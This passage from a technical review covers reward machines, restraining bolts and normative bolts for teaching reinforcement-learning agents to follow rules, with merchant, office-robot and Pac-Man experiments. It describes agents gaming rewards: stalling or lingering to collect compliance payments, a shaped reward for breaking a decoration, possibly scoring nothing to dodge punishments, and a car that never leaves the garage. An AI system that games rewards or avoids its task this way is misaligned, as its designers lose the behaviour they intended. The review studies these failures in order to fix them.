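Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If terminal states have potential 0, only −Φ(x₀) is left, which is fixed before the robot's first move. Every policy's return changes by that same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

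*Reward Machines* computes the potentials from the reward machine alone. It calculates the best discounted reward v(u) from each machine state u as if the robot could cause any event at each step. With γ = 0.9, the reward machine for the coffee task has v(*coffee*) = 1 and v(*empty*) = 0.9. The potential of each state is −v(u).

The robot now receives an extra 0.09 for each step it spends in *empty* and 0.1 for each step in *coffee*. Fetching the coffee adds 0, and reaching a terminal state adds 0.9 from *empty* or 1 from *coffee*. Three very different runs collect the same total:

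- Waiting forever without coffee adds 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.
- Fetching coffee at the first step and delivering it at the second adds 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Breaking a decoration at the first step adds 0.9 at once.

*Reward Machines* acknowledges that the robot in the third run gets a positive reward for breaking a decoration. It adds that the designer can't fix this by giving bad endings a lower potential, because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

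The mail ban has the same problem. Taking events one at a time, v(*empty*) is 0.81, so the shaped reward for a forbidden entry from *empty* is −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. With a penalty of 0.5, the shaped reward would be +0.31. The best policy would still obey the ban, but early in training, before the robot has good estimates of the value of later steps, a violation could look like a gain.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

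Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in two grid worlds and one world with continuous states. They compared it with hierarchical methods, which split a task into sub-tasks and learn a policy for each. In the grid worlds, QRM found optimal policies, while the hierarchical methods converged on worse ones. In the continuous world, QRM found better policies sooner.

The larger 2022 experiments compared CRM with plain learning on the product process and with a new hierarchical method, HRM, which trains a separate policy to follow each useful arrow of the reward machine as fast as possible. For the first arrow of the coffee task, that means going to the nearest coffee machine, even if using one further away would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

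In Office World, the robot had to learn four tasks, all with the ban on breaking decorations: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol the locations A, B, C and D. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. HRM started faster than CRM but ended with worse policies. When the robot had only the coffee-and-mail task to learn, CRM still won, but by a smaller margin because it could not share experience across tasks. A second grid, modelled on Minecraft, had ten crafting tasks such as "get iron, get wood, use factory". Rewards were much rarer in this grid, and the paper calls plain Q-learning "hopeless" there.

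Water world, a box of bouncing coloured balls, is the continuous domain that comes closest to a history-dependent ban. In one task the robot must touch red, then green, then blue, and fails if it touches any colour out of turn, so touching blue is forbidden until the robot has touched red and green. The learners used deep Q-networks, and CRM reached the best policies on this task alone and on all ten water-world tasks together. QRM did about as well as CRM with smaller networks. Shaping had helped CRM and Q-learning in the grids, but it made every method worse when they learned the ten tasks together.

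The last domain was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. In the first task, the runner received a reward of 1000 for each lap between two points and had 1000 steps to complete as many laps as it could. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps over 20 runs and HRM about 6, because the runner trained with HRM entered each turn at full speed and overshot. Plain learning was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation. In the second task, the runner had to pass a chain of checkpoints and received a reward only at the last one. HRM did best, reaching the last checkpoint in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and needed 120 steps in some runs, because imagining experiences in the other machine states seldom produced a reward.

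CRM's advantage comes with more computation per step, because it makes one update for each machine state. The results also provide little evidence about compliance during training. The grid and water-world experiments measured average reward per step, so a broken decoration counts only as a delivery that earned nothing.

### Neural memory and differentiable automata

A recurrent neural network has a memory that nobody has to design. It passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next and learns from the rewards what to keep in that vector. In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) compared such networks with reward machines and with a hybrid of the two.

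The hybrid writes the automaton as matrices, one per label, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. If the automaton is known, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the vector for the current state by the matrix for the label gives the next state. If a detector is unsure of the label, the network averages the matrices, weighted by the detector's probabilities. For example, if a camera gives an 80% chance that the robot has just collected the mail, the probabilities of the states *no mail*, *mail* and *violated* go from (1, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0). If the robot is then certain to have entered the office, they become (0, 0.8, 0.2), a 20% chance of a violation. Every operation is differentiable, so errors in the predicted reward can train the detector.

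The test was a grid with items such as a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. Some tasks required visits to items, in a set order or in any order, and others also banned certain items throughout. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, with ten runs per setting:

- The recurrent network had only the rewards to go on.
- The hybrid also had the machine, but had to learn to recognise the items.
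- The full reward machine had perfect labels as well.

When rewards marked progress through the task, the full machine always reached the maximum score of 100, the hybrid came close, and the recurrent network got stuck well below, especially on tasks with banned items. The network and the full machine also differed in their labels, so the gap between them does not isolate the value of the machine state. But the hybrid came close to the full machine even though it started without labels, which suggests that knowing the structure of the task accounted for much of the gain.

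When rewards came only at success or failure, the ranking of the methods became less clear. On tasks with banned items, both the full machine and the hybrid ended with a score of 0 because they learned to avoid the banned items but never completed the task. Umili and colleagues also warn against adding counterfactual experience while the detector is still learning, since it would multiply the detector's mistakes.

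Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained five kinds of neural memory, none of which received a machine state. One of their tasks needs about as much memory as tracking whether the owner has said yes. The agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. A machine can store the necessary information in three non-terminal states, for no cue yet, cue A and cue B. With a narrow field of view, three of the five networks still had success rates of about 50% after 20 million steps, no better than guessing. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar states raised all three above 90%, so their difficulty came more from finding the cue and acting on it than from storing one bit.

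A learned memory works better than a reward machine when there is a lot to store. In another task, the agent had to repeat a sequence of ten symbols backwards, using an alphabet of four symbols. Two standard recurrent networks did this correctly about 90% of the time. A reward machine that stores the sequence needs a separate state for each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

In Malegaonkar and colleagues' third task, the agent had to find an invisible path across a grid, and each step off the path sent it back to the start. When they added a penalty of 1/128 for each false step, the success rate of every network without an exploration bonus fell to zero. They argue that the penalty left the best policy unchanged, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But the agent can only find the path by making false steps, and the networks learned to stay where no step was penalized.

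## A travelling merchant forbidden to cut trees, and why rewarding compliance fails

The designer of the delivery robot wrote the task and the ban into a single reward machine. Often, though, one party trains a robot for a job and another wants to add rules without rebuilding it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for this case, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a set of LTLf or LDLf formulas φᵢ, each with a reward rᵢ that the agent receives on top of the rewards for its own task.

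### A bolt with its own sensors

The agent and the bolt observe different features of the same world. In one of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples, a robot serves at a cocktail party. It can detect its own position and the locations of people, drinks and snacks, and it earns a reward for any completed delivery. The bolt adds the rule that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that no minor gets alcohol. Checking this rule requires each guest's identity, age and items received so far, which only the bolt can detect.

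The bolt runs one automaton per formula. At every step it passes the robot the current automaton states and any reward due. The robot learns on the product process, but without seeing the labels that drive the automata.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning on this smaller product is enough to find an optimal policy. Their proof assumes that the hidden features don't help predict what happens next once the robot's own state and the automaton states are known. This is plausible at the party, because the guests sit in fixed places and the robot can learn by trial that the person at one table must not get beer. If the guests changed seats between runs, the robot would find out who was a minor only after serving the drink.

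In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute. In the video game Breakout, a bolt required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, and two agents with different sets of moves learned to do so. But De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee compliance during or after training, since a bolt's requirements can be impossible to meet.

### The merchant's map

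*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) examines whether a bolt can enforce norms, which may be conditional, have exceptions, or come into force because someone has broken another norm. The test environment is the Travelling Merchant, a grid game from *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni).

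The merchant walks from home to a market on the other side of the map, extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks along the way. It earns points for extracting resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else. Bandits attack on dangerous squares. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods by unloading, or try to escape, which always fails in these experiments. Without norms, it learned to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits.

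The counterexample uses a smaller map with one dangerous square, one rock and one tree. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and unloading it at the market earns 100. The merchant can fight or extract and still move on in the same step. The rule forbids taking wood:

φ = □(at_tree → ¬extract).

The bolt pays r at each step on which the merchant is complying with φ.

### Three policies and two incompatible conditions

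The merchant starts on the dangerous square at step 0. It can reach the rock at step 2, the tree at step 4 and the market at step 10. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

- *Obey.* The merchant fights its way out, takes the ore, leaves the tree alone and sells the ore.
- *Ignore.* It takes both the ore and the wood and sells them, losing r once, at step 4.
- *Stall.* It stays on the dangerous square and tries to escape 15 times, until it has taken the maximum damage and the run ends with a penalty of 50.

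Their values from the dangerous square are

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + ⋯ + γ⁹)

V(ignore) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + ⋯ + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(stall) = r(1 + γ + ⋯ + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

For obeying to beat ignoring, the reward lost at the tree has to outweigh the wood:

rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, so r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

With γ = 0.9, this means r > 103.1441.

For obeying to beat stalling, the ore has to outweigh the five extra payments that a stalling merchant collects at steps 10 to 14:

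50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴).

Dividing by the bracket gives r < 59.9930. No number is both above 103.1441 and below 59.9930, so no reward makes obeying the best policy. Putting three rewards into the formulas shows what happens instead (arithmetic; the best policy is in bold):

| r | Obey | Ignore | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
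| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

The merchant still cuts the tree when the reward for compliance is small. Raising the reward eventually stops the cutting, but the merchant then no longer goes to market.

One could reply by changing the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.8, the two conditions work out to r > 76.2 and r < 123.3, which a reward of 100 satisfies. Neufeld and colleagues answer that the discount factor may already be tuned to the merchant's main task. There is also a fourth policy, where the merchant lingers for k steps, collecting r each time, and then obeys. Its value is r(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏV(obey), which exceeds V(obey) whenever r/(1 − γ) does. At γ = 0.8 that happens for every r above 79.6, so only rewards between 76.2 and 79.6 still work. At γ = 0.9, lingering beats obeying at once as soon as r exceeds 21.6153.

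A second possible reply concerns the value for *ignore*, which assumes that the merchant loses r only at the moment of cutting. Under a strict reading, □ makes the formula false from then on, so the merchant would lose every later payment too. Obeying would then beat ignoring for any r above 22.0130 (arithmetic). But the merchant lingers once r is above 21.6153, so any reward large enough to save the tree would also make the merchant linger.

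The counterexample counts against rewarding compliance step by step, and restraining bolts can avoid it by rewarding compliance once, at the end of an episode. De Giacomo and colleagues, like Brafman and colleagues, allow this through a label *Done*. If the merchant received a reward r for compliance together with its sale at the market, obeying the prohibition would bring more reward than ignoring it for r above about 194.1, and lingering would only delay the reward (arithmetic). However, a merchant that had already cut one tree would have lost all of r, so it would lose nothing more by cutting the others.

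### Compliance by default

The merchant is rewarded for stalling because an implication is true whenever its condition is false, as with the coffee rule □(requests → ◇serves). The dangerous square has no tree, so the merchant complies there whatever it does. More generally, Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the condition β never occurs, the automaton for □(β → φ) is in an accepting state after every step. In their experiments, merchants with such bolts got stuck in cycles.

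AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account for general readers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop at a crossing when pedestrians are present. A car rewarded for satisfying this rule would earn the reward on every empty road, so it might learn to prolong its trip.

Giving a reward of r at every step except a breach is the same as giving r at every step and subtracting r at each breach. In a process that never ends, the constant reward adds r/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But the merchant's run ends when it reaches the market, so the constant reward rewards the merchant for staying on the road. Rewarding compliance with an unconditional ban such as "never strike anyone" would have the same effect, because an idle agent complies at every step.

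A 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang trains neural networks to follow temporal-logic rules. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) points out that this method still rewards compliance and is open to the same procrastination.

### Punishing violations instead

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's remedy is the normative restraining bolt. It pairs each norm's violation specification ψ, a formula that is true exactly when someone has broken the norm, with a negative reward −r. For the ban on cutting trees, negating the compliance formula gives

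ψ = ¬□(at_tree → ¬extract) ≡ ◇(at_tree ∧ extract).

The 2024 paper does not recompute the three values, but the arithmetic is short. Removing the payments for compliance leaves

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ ≈ 75.37

V(ignore) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − rγ⁴ ≈ 143.04 − 0.6561r

V(stall) = −50γ¹⁵ ≈ −10.29.

Obeying now beats stalling for every r, and it beats ignoring when r > 50 + 100γ⁶. This lower bound is the same as before, but there is no longer an upper bound, so every punishment above 103.1441 works. Lingering for k steps only multiplies the 75.37 by γᵏ.

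The lower bound on the punishment depends on the wood's selling price. If the market paid 1,000 points per resource instead of 100, the punishment would have to exceed 581.4. Neufeld and colleagues found their punishments by trial and error. Later methods search for them automatically, including for norms that conflict.

### Deadlines, exceptions and duties after a breach

Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obligation. In each, β is the condition that triggers the obligation and α is what the agent must do or bring about. If there is a deadline, it is an event δ.

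| Obligation | Requirement | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ("punctual") | α whenever β is true | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | α at every step from β until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | α at least once after β and before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the ban on cutting trees is an immediate obligation with α = ¬extract.

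Suppose a robot must keep silent from the moment it enters a library until it leaves. This is a maintenance obligation, and the robot violates it by speaking at any step before it leaves. Speaking on the step on which it leaves is also a violation, because "until" requires ¬δ only at the steps before the breach. The achievement formula is just as strict. Under it, a book due before closing time is late if the borrower returns it on the step on which the library closes. If the deadline never arrives, there is no violation.

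A permission serves as an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the merchant must not cut trees but may take wood if it has none. The bolt then contains two pairs:

- ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) : −100
- ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) : +100

When the merchant has no wood, cutting a tree makes both formulas true and the rewards cancel. When it already has wood, only the first formula is true and it loses 100. The two amounts have to match, since a larger positive reward would reward the merchant overall for using the permission. The rule depends on whether the merchant has wood, not on how many trees it has cut, so if it handed its wood to bandits, it could cut another tree without a net penalty.

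A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone has broken another norm. AIhub's example comes from driving. A car must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, but if the one behind is too close, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. Joining such norms in one formula doesn't work. Suppose the merchant must avoid dangerous squares, and if bandits attack it on one, it must unload its goods instead of fighting. The conjunction is

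□¬at_danger ∧ □((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload).

Any run that satisfies the first half also satisfies the second, so the conjunction is equivalent to □¬at_danger. Once the merchant enters a dangerous square, the formula is false, whether the merchant then fights or unloads.

The bolt avoids this problem by giving each norm its own automaton and its own punishment:

- ◇at_danger : −5
- ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) : −120

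A merchant attacked on a dangerous square loses 5 for that step if it unloads and 125 if it fights. Checking the second norm requires the action as a label. De Giacomo and colleagues' automata read only features of the resulting state, so Neufeld and colleagues changed the product process to let the automata also read actions.

Avoiding danger is the primary duty, but the secondary duty carries the larger punishment here. The size of each punishment reflects what the merchant gives up by complying, not how important each norm is. The merchant gives up more by losing its whole inventory than by making a detour.

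### Resetting the automaton after a breach

A formula that starts with "eventually" stays true after the first breach, as does the condition of having ever served an unrequested cup. If the bolt penalises the merchant at every step from then on, cutting a second tree adds no further penalty, and the merchant gains by ending the run early rather than by stalling.

Punishing only the first breach is no better. Suppose the small map has a second tree, which the merchant passes at step 6, and the punishment is 120. Discounted to the start, the figures are as follows (arithmetic):

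| Tree | Gain from cutting | Punishment, if applied |
|---|---|---|
| First, at step 4 | 67.7 | 78.7 |
| Second, at step 6 | 61.4 | 63.8 |

The merchant leaves both trees alone if the bolt punishes every breach, but cuts both if it punishes only the first, because the wood is worth 129.1 and the single punishment is 78.7. When only the first breach is punished, the merchant would either comply throughout or ignore the rule after breaking it once.

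Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach. For immediate and achievement obligations, any transition into an accepting state triggers the punishment and then returns the automaton to its starting state, so that it can detect another breach. For maintenance obligations, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the obligation is still in force. For example, if a robot speaks in the library, returning to the starting state would erase the record that the robot had entered, and it could then talk without further punishment until it left.

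*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) builds the resetting rule into the definition of the product process. Read literally, the definition still leaves a gap when the trigger and the breach happen on the same step. If a robot speaks on the step when it enters the library, the automaton moves straight from the starting state to an accepting one. The "previous" state is then the starting state, so the robot is punished once and the automaton does not record that the duty of silence has begun. The gap closes if the label stays true for as long as the robot is inside, instead of marking only the moment of entry.

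Resetting also matters for exceptions. Without it, both automata would stay in accepting states after the merchant lawfully cut its first tree, and their −100 and +100 would cancel at every later step, even if the merchant then cut a second, forbidden tree.

### What the merchant learned

The 2024 paper reports three case studies on the full map, each after 5,000 training episodes.

The "pacifist" merchant was subject to the two norms about danger, with punishments of 5 and 120. The experimenters forced it to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous square. It unloaded its goods there, as the contrary-to-duty obligation required. When it later had a choice, it avoided a second dangerous square, although the route through that square offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without resetting, the merchant would not have avoided the second square,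 since it would have been liable to punishment either way.

The "environmentally friendly" merchant had the ban on cutting trees and the exception for a merchant without wood. It cut exactly one tree. The "early" merchant had to reach the market before sunset after leaving home, with the violation specification

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

and a punishment of 50. It took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

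These cases show that the encodings can produce the intended behaviour, but each is one learned path on one small map, with punishments that the experimenters chose by hand. The 2025 paper instead calculated the smallest sufficient punishments, which were 2.9 and 67.7 for the pacifist norms and 88.1 for the ban on cutting trees. In one of its experiments, the permission to take wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second after the permission took effect, and then obeyed the ban again.

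That paper also describes a merchant that stalled under a punishment. It could move in any direction, and its only rule was a ban on dangerous squares. Every route to the market crossed those squares, so it could not do its job without breaking the rule, and it circled near its home until time ran out. Unlike the merchant that stalled for rewards, it gained nothing from the delay beyond avoiding a violation.

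### Whether a formula can express an obligation

Neufeld and colleagues accept an objection from the logic of norms that no LTLf formula expresses obligation itself. A formula describes what happens in a run. The formula □(at_tree → ¬extract) is false of a run in which the merchant cuts a tree, but the merchant was still obliged not to cut it. Two obligations can also conflict while both remain in force, whereas two contradictory formulas cannot both be true of the same run.

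Their reply draws on the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed defining α as obligatory if failing to bring it about necessarily leads to a sanction. In a normative bolt, the formula only identifies the breach, and the negative reward is the sanction. Together they represent the norm, so the formula can be true of a run without cancelling the norm.

An alternative is to reason about obligations directly. Neufeld's 2022 paper *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* used a theorem prover for deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The program translated the current state and the norms into a logical theory and punished the agent if the theory implied that its action was forbidden. This approach can also handle rules about what counts as what, such as which actions count as "benevolent". But the 2024 paper notes that it neglects norms that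 extend over time and describes it as computationally demanding. An automaton, by contrast, only has to look up its next state in a table.

Anderson's reply explains how a bolt can represent a norm that the agent breaks, but it doesn't make the norm a side constraint, because the agent can still weigh the sanction against other rewards. The 2025 paper proves that, when the norms do not conflict, a policy optimal for every norm minimises the expected discounted number of breaches of each. Such a policy can require one breach now to prevent two breaches five steps later, since with γ = 0.9 the later pair counts as 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.18 breaches. A deontologist rejected this trade in the case of Ana's promises, and no choice of r excludes it, because r multiplies both sides. To rule it out, a designer has to remove the forbidden action from the merchant's choices.

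## Pac-Man under conflicting norms

Removing forbidden actions does not help when every available action breaks some norm. Suppose the travelling merchant must reach the market before sunset and avoid dangerous squares, but every route to the market crosses one. The merchant will break one of these norms, so somebody has to decide which. With the normative bolts of 2024, the designer had to try out punishments until the merchant broke the right norm. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, where the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the punishments.

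### One objective per norm

An ordered bolt gives each norm its own reward function, which is −1 on any step that breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The merchant's trading has a separate reward function. The learner keeps one Q-table for the task and one for each norm, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + ⋯ + r_N Q_N(s, a),

where rᵢ is the punishment for breaking norm i, and s includes the automaton states. The total reward is the same as under an ordinary normative bolt. But with separate tables, the designer can switch a norm off by setting its punishment to zero.

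The ranking first selects the policies with the fewest expected breaches of the top norm. Among these, it selects those with the fewest expected breaches of the second norm, and so on down the list. The merchant's profit only decides between policies that tie on every norm.

A constructed example shows how a ranking leads to punishments. The merchant has three policies, and there is no discounting.

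| Policy | Deadlines missed | Dangerous squares entered | Trading reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Rich route | 0 | 2 | 100 |

If meeting the deadline ranks above avoiding danger, the merchant should take the direct route. Let t be the punishment for missing the deadline and d the punishment for each dangerous square. The direct route is better than the rich one if 30 − d > 100 − 2d, which means d > 70. It is better than staying at home if 30 − d > −t, which means t > d − 30. The smallest punishments that work are just above 70 for danger and just above 40 for the deadline. The deadline needs the smaller punishment, even though it ranks higher, because the merchant already has a reason to go to market.

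Each of these policies is best for some choice of punishments. The set of all such policies is called the convex hull. A policy of taking the rich route and selling nothing would be outside it, since selling the goods is better at any punishment. Neufeld and colleagues compute the hull with a form of value iteration, then use a linear program to find the punishments with the smallest sum that make the policy that respects the ranking better than all the others.

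On the merchant's full map, this gave 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for danger. With both norms, the merchant no longer circled near its home. It crossed the first dangerous square, reached the market before sunset and avoided a second dangerous square, although the route through that square offered more resources.

### What the ranking guarantees, and at what cost

The proof that one policy can minimise the breaches of every norm assumes that each state of the product process has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once. For conflicting norms, Neufeld and colleagues drop this assumption and instead require a complete ranking of the norms. They prove that a policy respecting the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal under the computed punishments respects it.

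As before, the breaches are discounted. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it does not apply to a merchant that is still learning. The merchant learns by trial and error, but calculating the punishments with the usual form of value iteration requires knowing the transition probabilities.

Computing the hull can take a lot of time and memory because it can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state. For the merchant's two norms, it took about two and a half hours on one processor core. Neufeld and colleagues reported using less than 256 GB of memory, while the 2026 follow-up study gives the figure as up to 256 GB. The designer only has to compute the hull once, before training. Suspending a norm later may require solving the linear program again, but not recomputing the hull.

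### The maze and its norms

For the follow-up, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler chose a version of Pac-Man in which computing the hull would be infeasible. The maze measures 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each.

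The experiments combine four norms:

- *Vegan.* Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- *Blue permitted.* It may eat the blue ghost, as an exception to the first norm. A Pac-Man with both norms is "vegetarian".
- *Hungry.* It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- *Penalty.* If it eats a ghost, it must give up a turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

*Hungry* requires memory because the maze doesn't show whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost. It also conflicts with *vegan*, but the experimenters ranked *hungry* higher. Eating a ghost takes the score past 100 on the same step, so the violation specification for such obligations, read literally, would count the ghost as eaten too late. The labels in the experiment evidently avoid this problem, since Pac-Man could comply.

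The highest possible score is 1,795, including 800 points for eating four ghosts. By subtraction, the maximum is 995 for a vegan game and 1,195 for a game in which Pac-Man eats one ghost.

### Automaton states as inputs to a network

Neufeld and colleagues used neural networks because a Q-table for this maze would be far too large, particularly since each norm multiplies the number of states. Each network receives 83 features of the game, such as the position of the nearest food, plus one input for each automaton state. That input is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise, so the network doesn't need its own memory of past events.

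They trained the networks with two standard algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each action, like a Q-table. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and limits how much they can change in one update. Training each policy took up to 20 million steps, about five hours on one core.

The punishments couldn't be calculated, so an optimisation program searched for them, trying 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000 points for each set of norms. Each trial trained five policies and played 1,000 games with each. With *vegan* alone, larger punishments reduced both the violations and the score until both levelled off. The search settled on 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. With *hungry* added, too large a punishment for eating ghosts made Pac-Man miss the deadline more often.

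The search also reproduced the policy the earlier merchant learned, although it found different punishments from the exact method, which looks for the smallest ones.

### How Pac-Man behaved

The final figures are averages over 20 newly trained policies, each playing 10,000 games. Without norms, DQN won 84% of its games with an average score of 1,490, and PPO won 85% with 1,498. Both ate about 3.7 of the four possible ghosts per game. In 65% of its games, DQN reached 100 points without having eaten a ghost, and PPO did so in 73%.

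The ban on eating ghosts worked well on its own. DQN ate 0.009 ghosts per game and PPO 0.005. DQN won 93% of games and PPO 89%. Their scores fell to 869 and 839, still more than 80% of the maximum possible without eating ghosts.

When Pac-Man was allowed to eat the blue ghost, DQN ate it 1.9 times per game and the orange ghost 0.05 times, scoring 1,214. PPO kept the ban but ate only 0.7 blue ghosts per game and scored 963. According to Neufeld and colleagues, this is probably because PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

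With *hungry* alone, DQN missed the deadline in 12% of games and PPO in 6%. They won 82% and 83% of games, with scores of 1,438 and 1,441.

When the *hungry* and *vegan* norms both apply, Pac-Man should eat exactly one ghost before an early deadline. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games and missed the deadline in 3.6%. It won 82% of its games, with an average score of 909. DQN ate 0.09 ghosts per game and missed the deadline in 41% of games. It won only 18% of its games, with an average score of 44.

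It follows from these last two numbers that in at least half of its games, DQN neither missed the deadline nor ate a ghost, so it must have finished those games with fewer than 100 points. The deadline never arrives below 100 points, so a Pac-Man that scores almost nothing avoids both punishments. DQN may have learned to exploit this, or it may have failed to learn the game. The punishments had also come from a search with PPO, although DQN had already done much worse than PPO on these norms in preliminary runs with hand-picked punishments.

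DQN recovered when the *penalty* norm was added. It won 77% of games, scored 856, ate 0.86 ghosts per game, missed the deadline in 12% of games and always gave up its turn. PPO won 90% of games, scored 1,030, ate 1.10 ghosts per game and almost always gave up its turn. Each set of norms had its own search for punishments, so the improvement may come from better punishments rather than the extra norm.

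Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game, with the automaton states still supplied separately. The agent followed the vegan norm about as well as before, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game. However, it ate the forbidden orange ghost twice as often as the agent trained on features, because scared ghosts turn similar pale colours. Training on images failed for the conflicting norms because the punishment for missing the deadline comes long after Pac-Man could have eaten a ghost, and the network could not learn the connection.

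Two methods from 2025 can be compared with the bolts on the simpler norms. Both use a hand-written logical model of the game to plan how to avoid violations. The better of the two, OFTEN-DEEPRL by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, ate 0.06 ghosts per game under the vegan norm, several times more than either bolt. On the vegetarian norms, it had 0.03 violations per game, fewer than DQN's 0.05 but slightly more than PPO's 0.02. The bolts needed no model of the game but took more training steps.

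### The car that stays in the garage

Searching for punishments requires a way to score the resulting policies. Neufeld and colleagues argue against using the ordered bolts' strict ranking for this, giving the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict ranking the car never leaves, no matter how small the risk or how important the trip.

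Something similar happened earlier, in Neufeld's 2022 experiments with a different Pac-Man maze. One of her learners gave strict priority to avoiding violations. When it had to estimate values from a few features of the maze, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. In a smaller maze, where values were stored in exact tables, the same method had won 82% of games. The use of estimates may be part of the reason. Under a strict ranking, the score matters only when actions tie on avoiding violations, and estimated values almost never tie exactly.

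The argument applies to norms that an agent can break by accident. Pac-Man can eat a ghost unintentionally if it bumps into one while swallowing a power pellet, or if two scared ghosts trap it in a corridor. However, a robot told never to open a certain letter can comply with certainty while doing everything else it has to do, so ranking such a ban strictly first would not prevent it from acting.

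Neufeld and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a weighted sum. They rate a policy by

ζ = (average score / highest possible score) + Σ b^w(i) × (1 − vᵢ/mᵢ),

where vᵢ is the average number of violations of norm i per game, mᵢ is the largest possible number, and w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms can share a rank. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest rating is the one a strict ranking would choose. If b is close to 1, every norm counts about as much as the score. The experiments used b = 10. Pac-Man itself never receives ζ, which only serves to choose the punishments.

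Two of the trained agents show what b does. Both had to obey *hungry* (rank 2) and the vegetarian norms (rank 1), under which Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost at most twice.

| Agent | Deadline missed | Orange ghosts per game | Score | ζ at b = 10 | ζ at b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 1,194 | **103.8** | 28.5 |
| DQN, second set of punishments | 7.8% | 0.05 | 1,182 | 102.6 | **28.6** |

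(The ratings are calculated, and the higher one is in bold.) PPO misses the deadline slightly less often than DQN but eats about eight times as many orange ghosts. PPO has the higher rating at b = 10, and DQN does at b = 5. Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied b for the punishments in their search. Raising b improved compliance with *hungry* only marginally and made compliance with the lower norm much worse.

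With the weighted sum, the car leaves the garage, but perhaps too readily. Suppose avoiding collisions is its only norm, with rank 1, and p is the chance of a collision on a trip. Staying put has a rating of b and driving has a rating of 1 + b(1 − p), so driving is better whenever p is below 1/b. At b = 10, the car would drive even if almost one trip in ten ended in a collision. To lower that limit to one in a million, b has to be a million. By choosing b, the designer decides how many completed trips offset one collision, and a value that suits a video game is no guide to the right one for traffic.

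### Suspending a norm for a price

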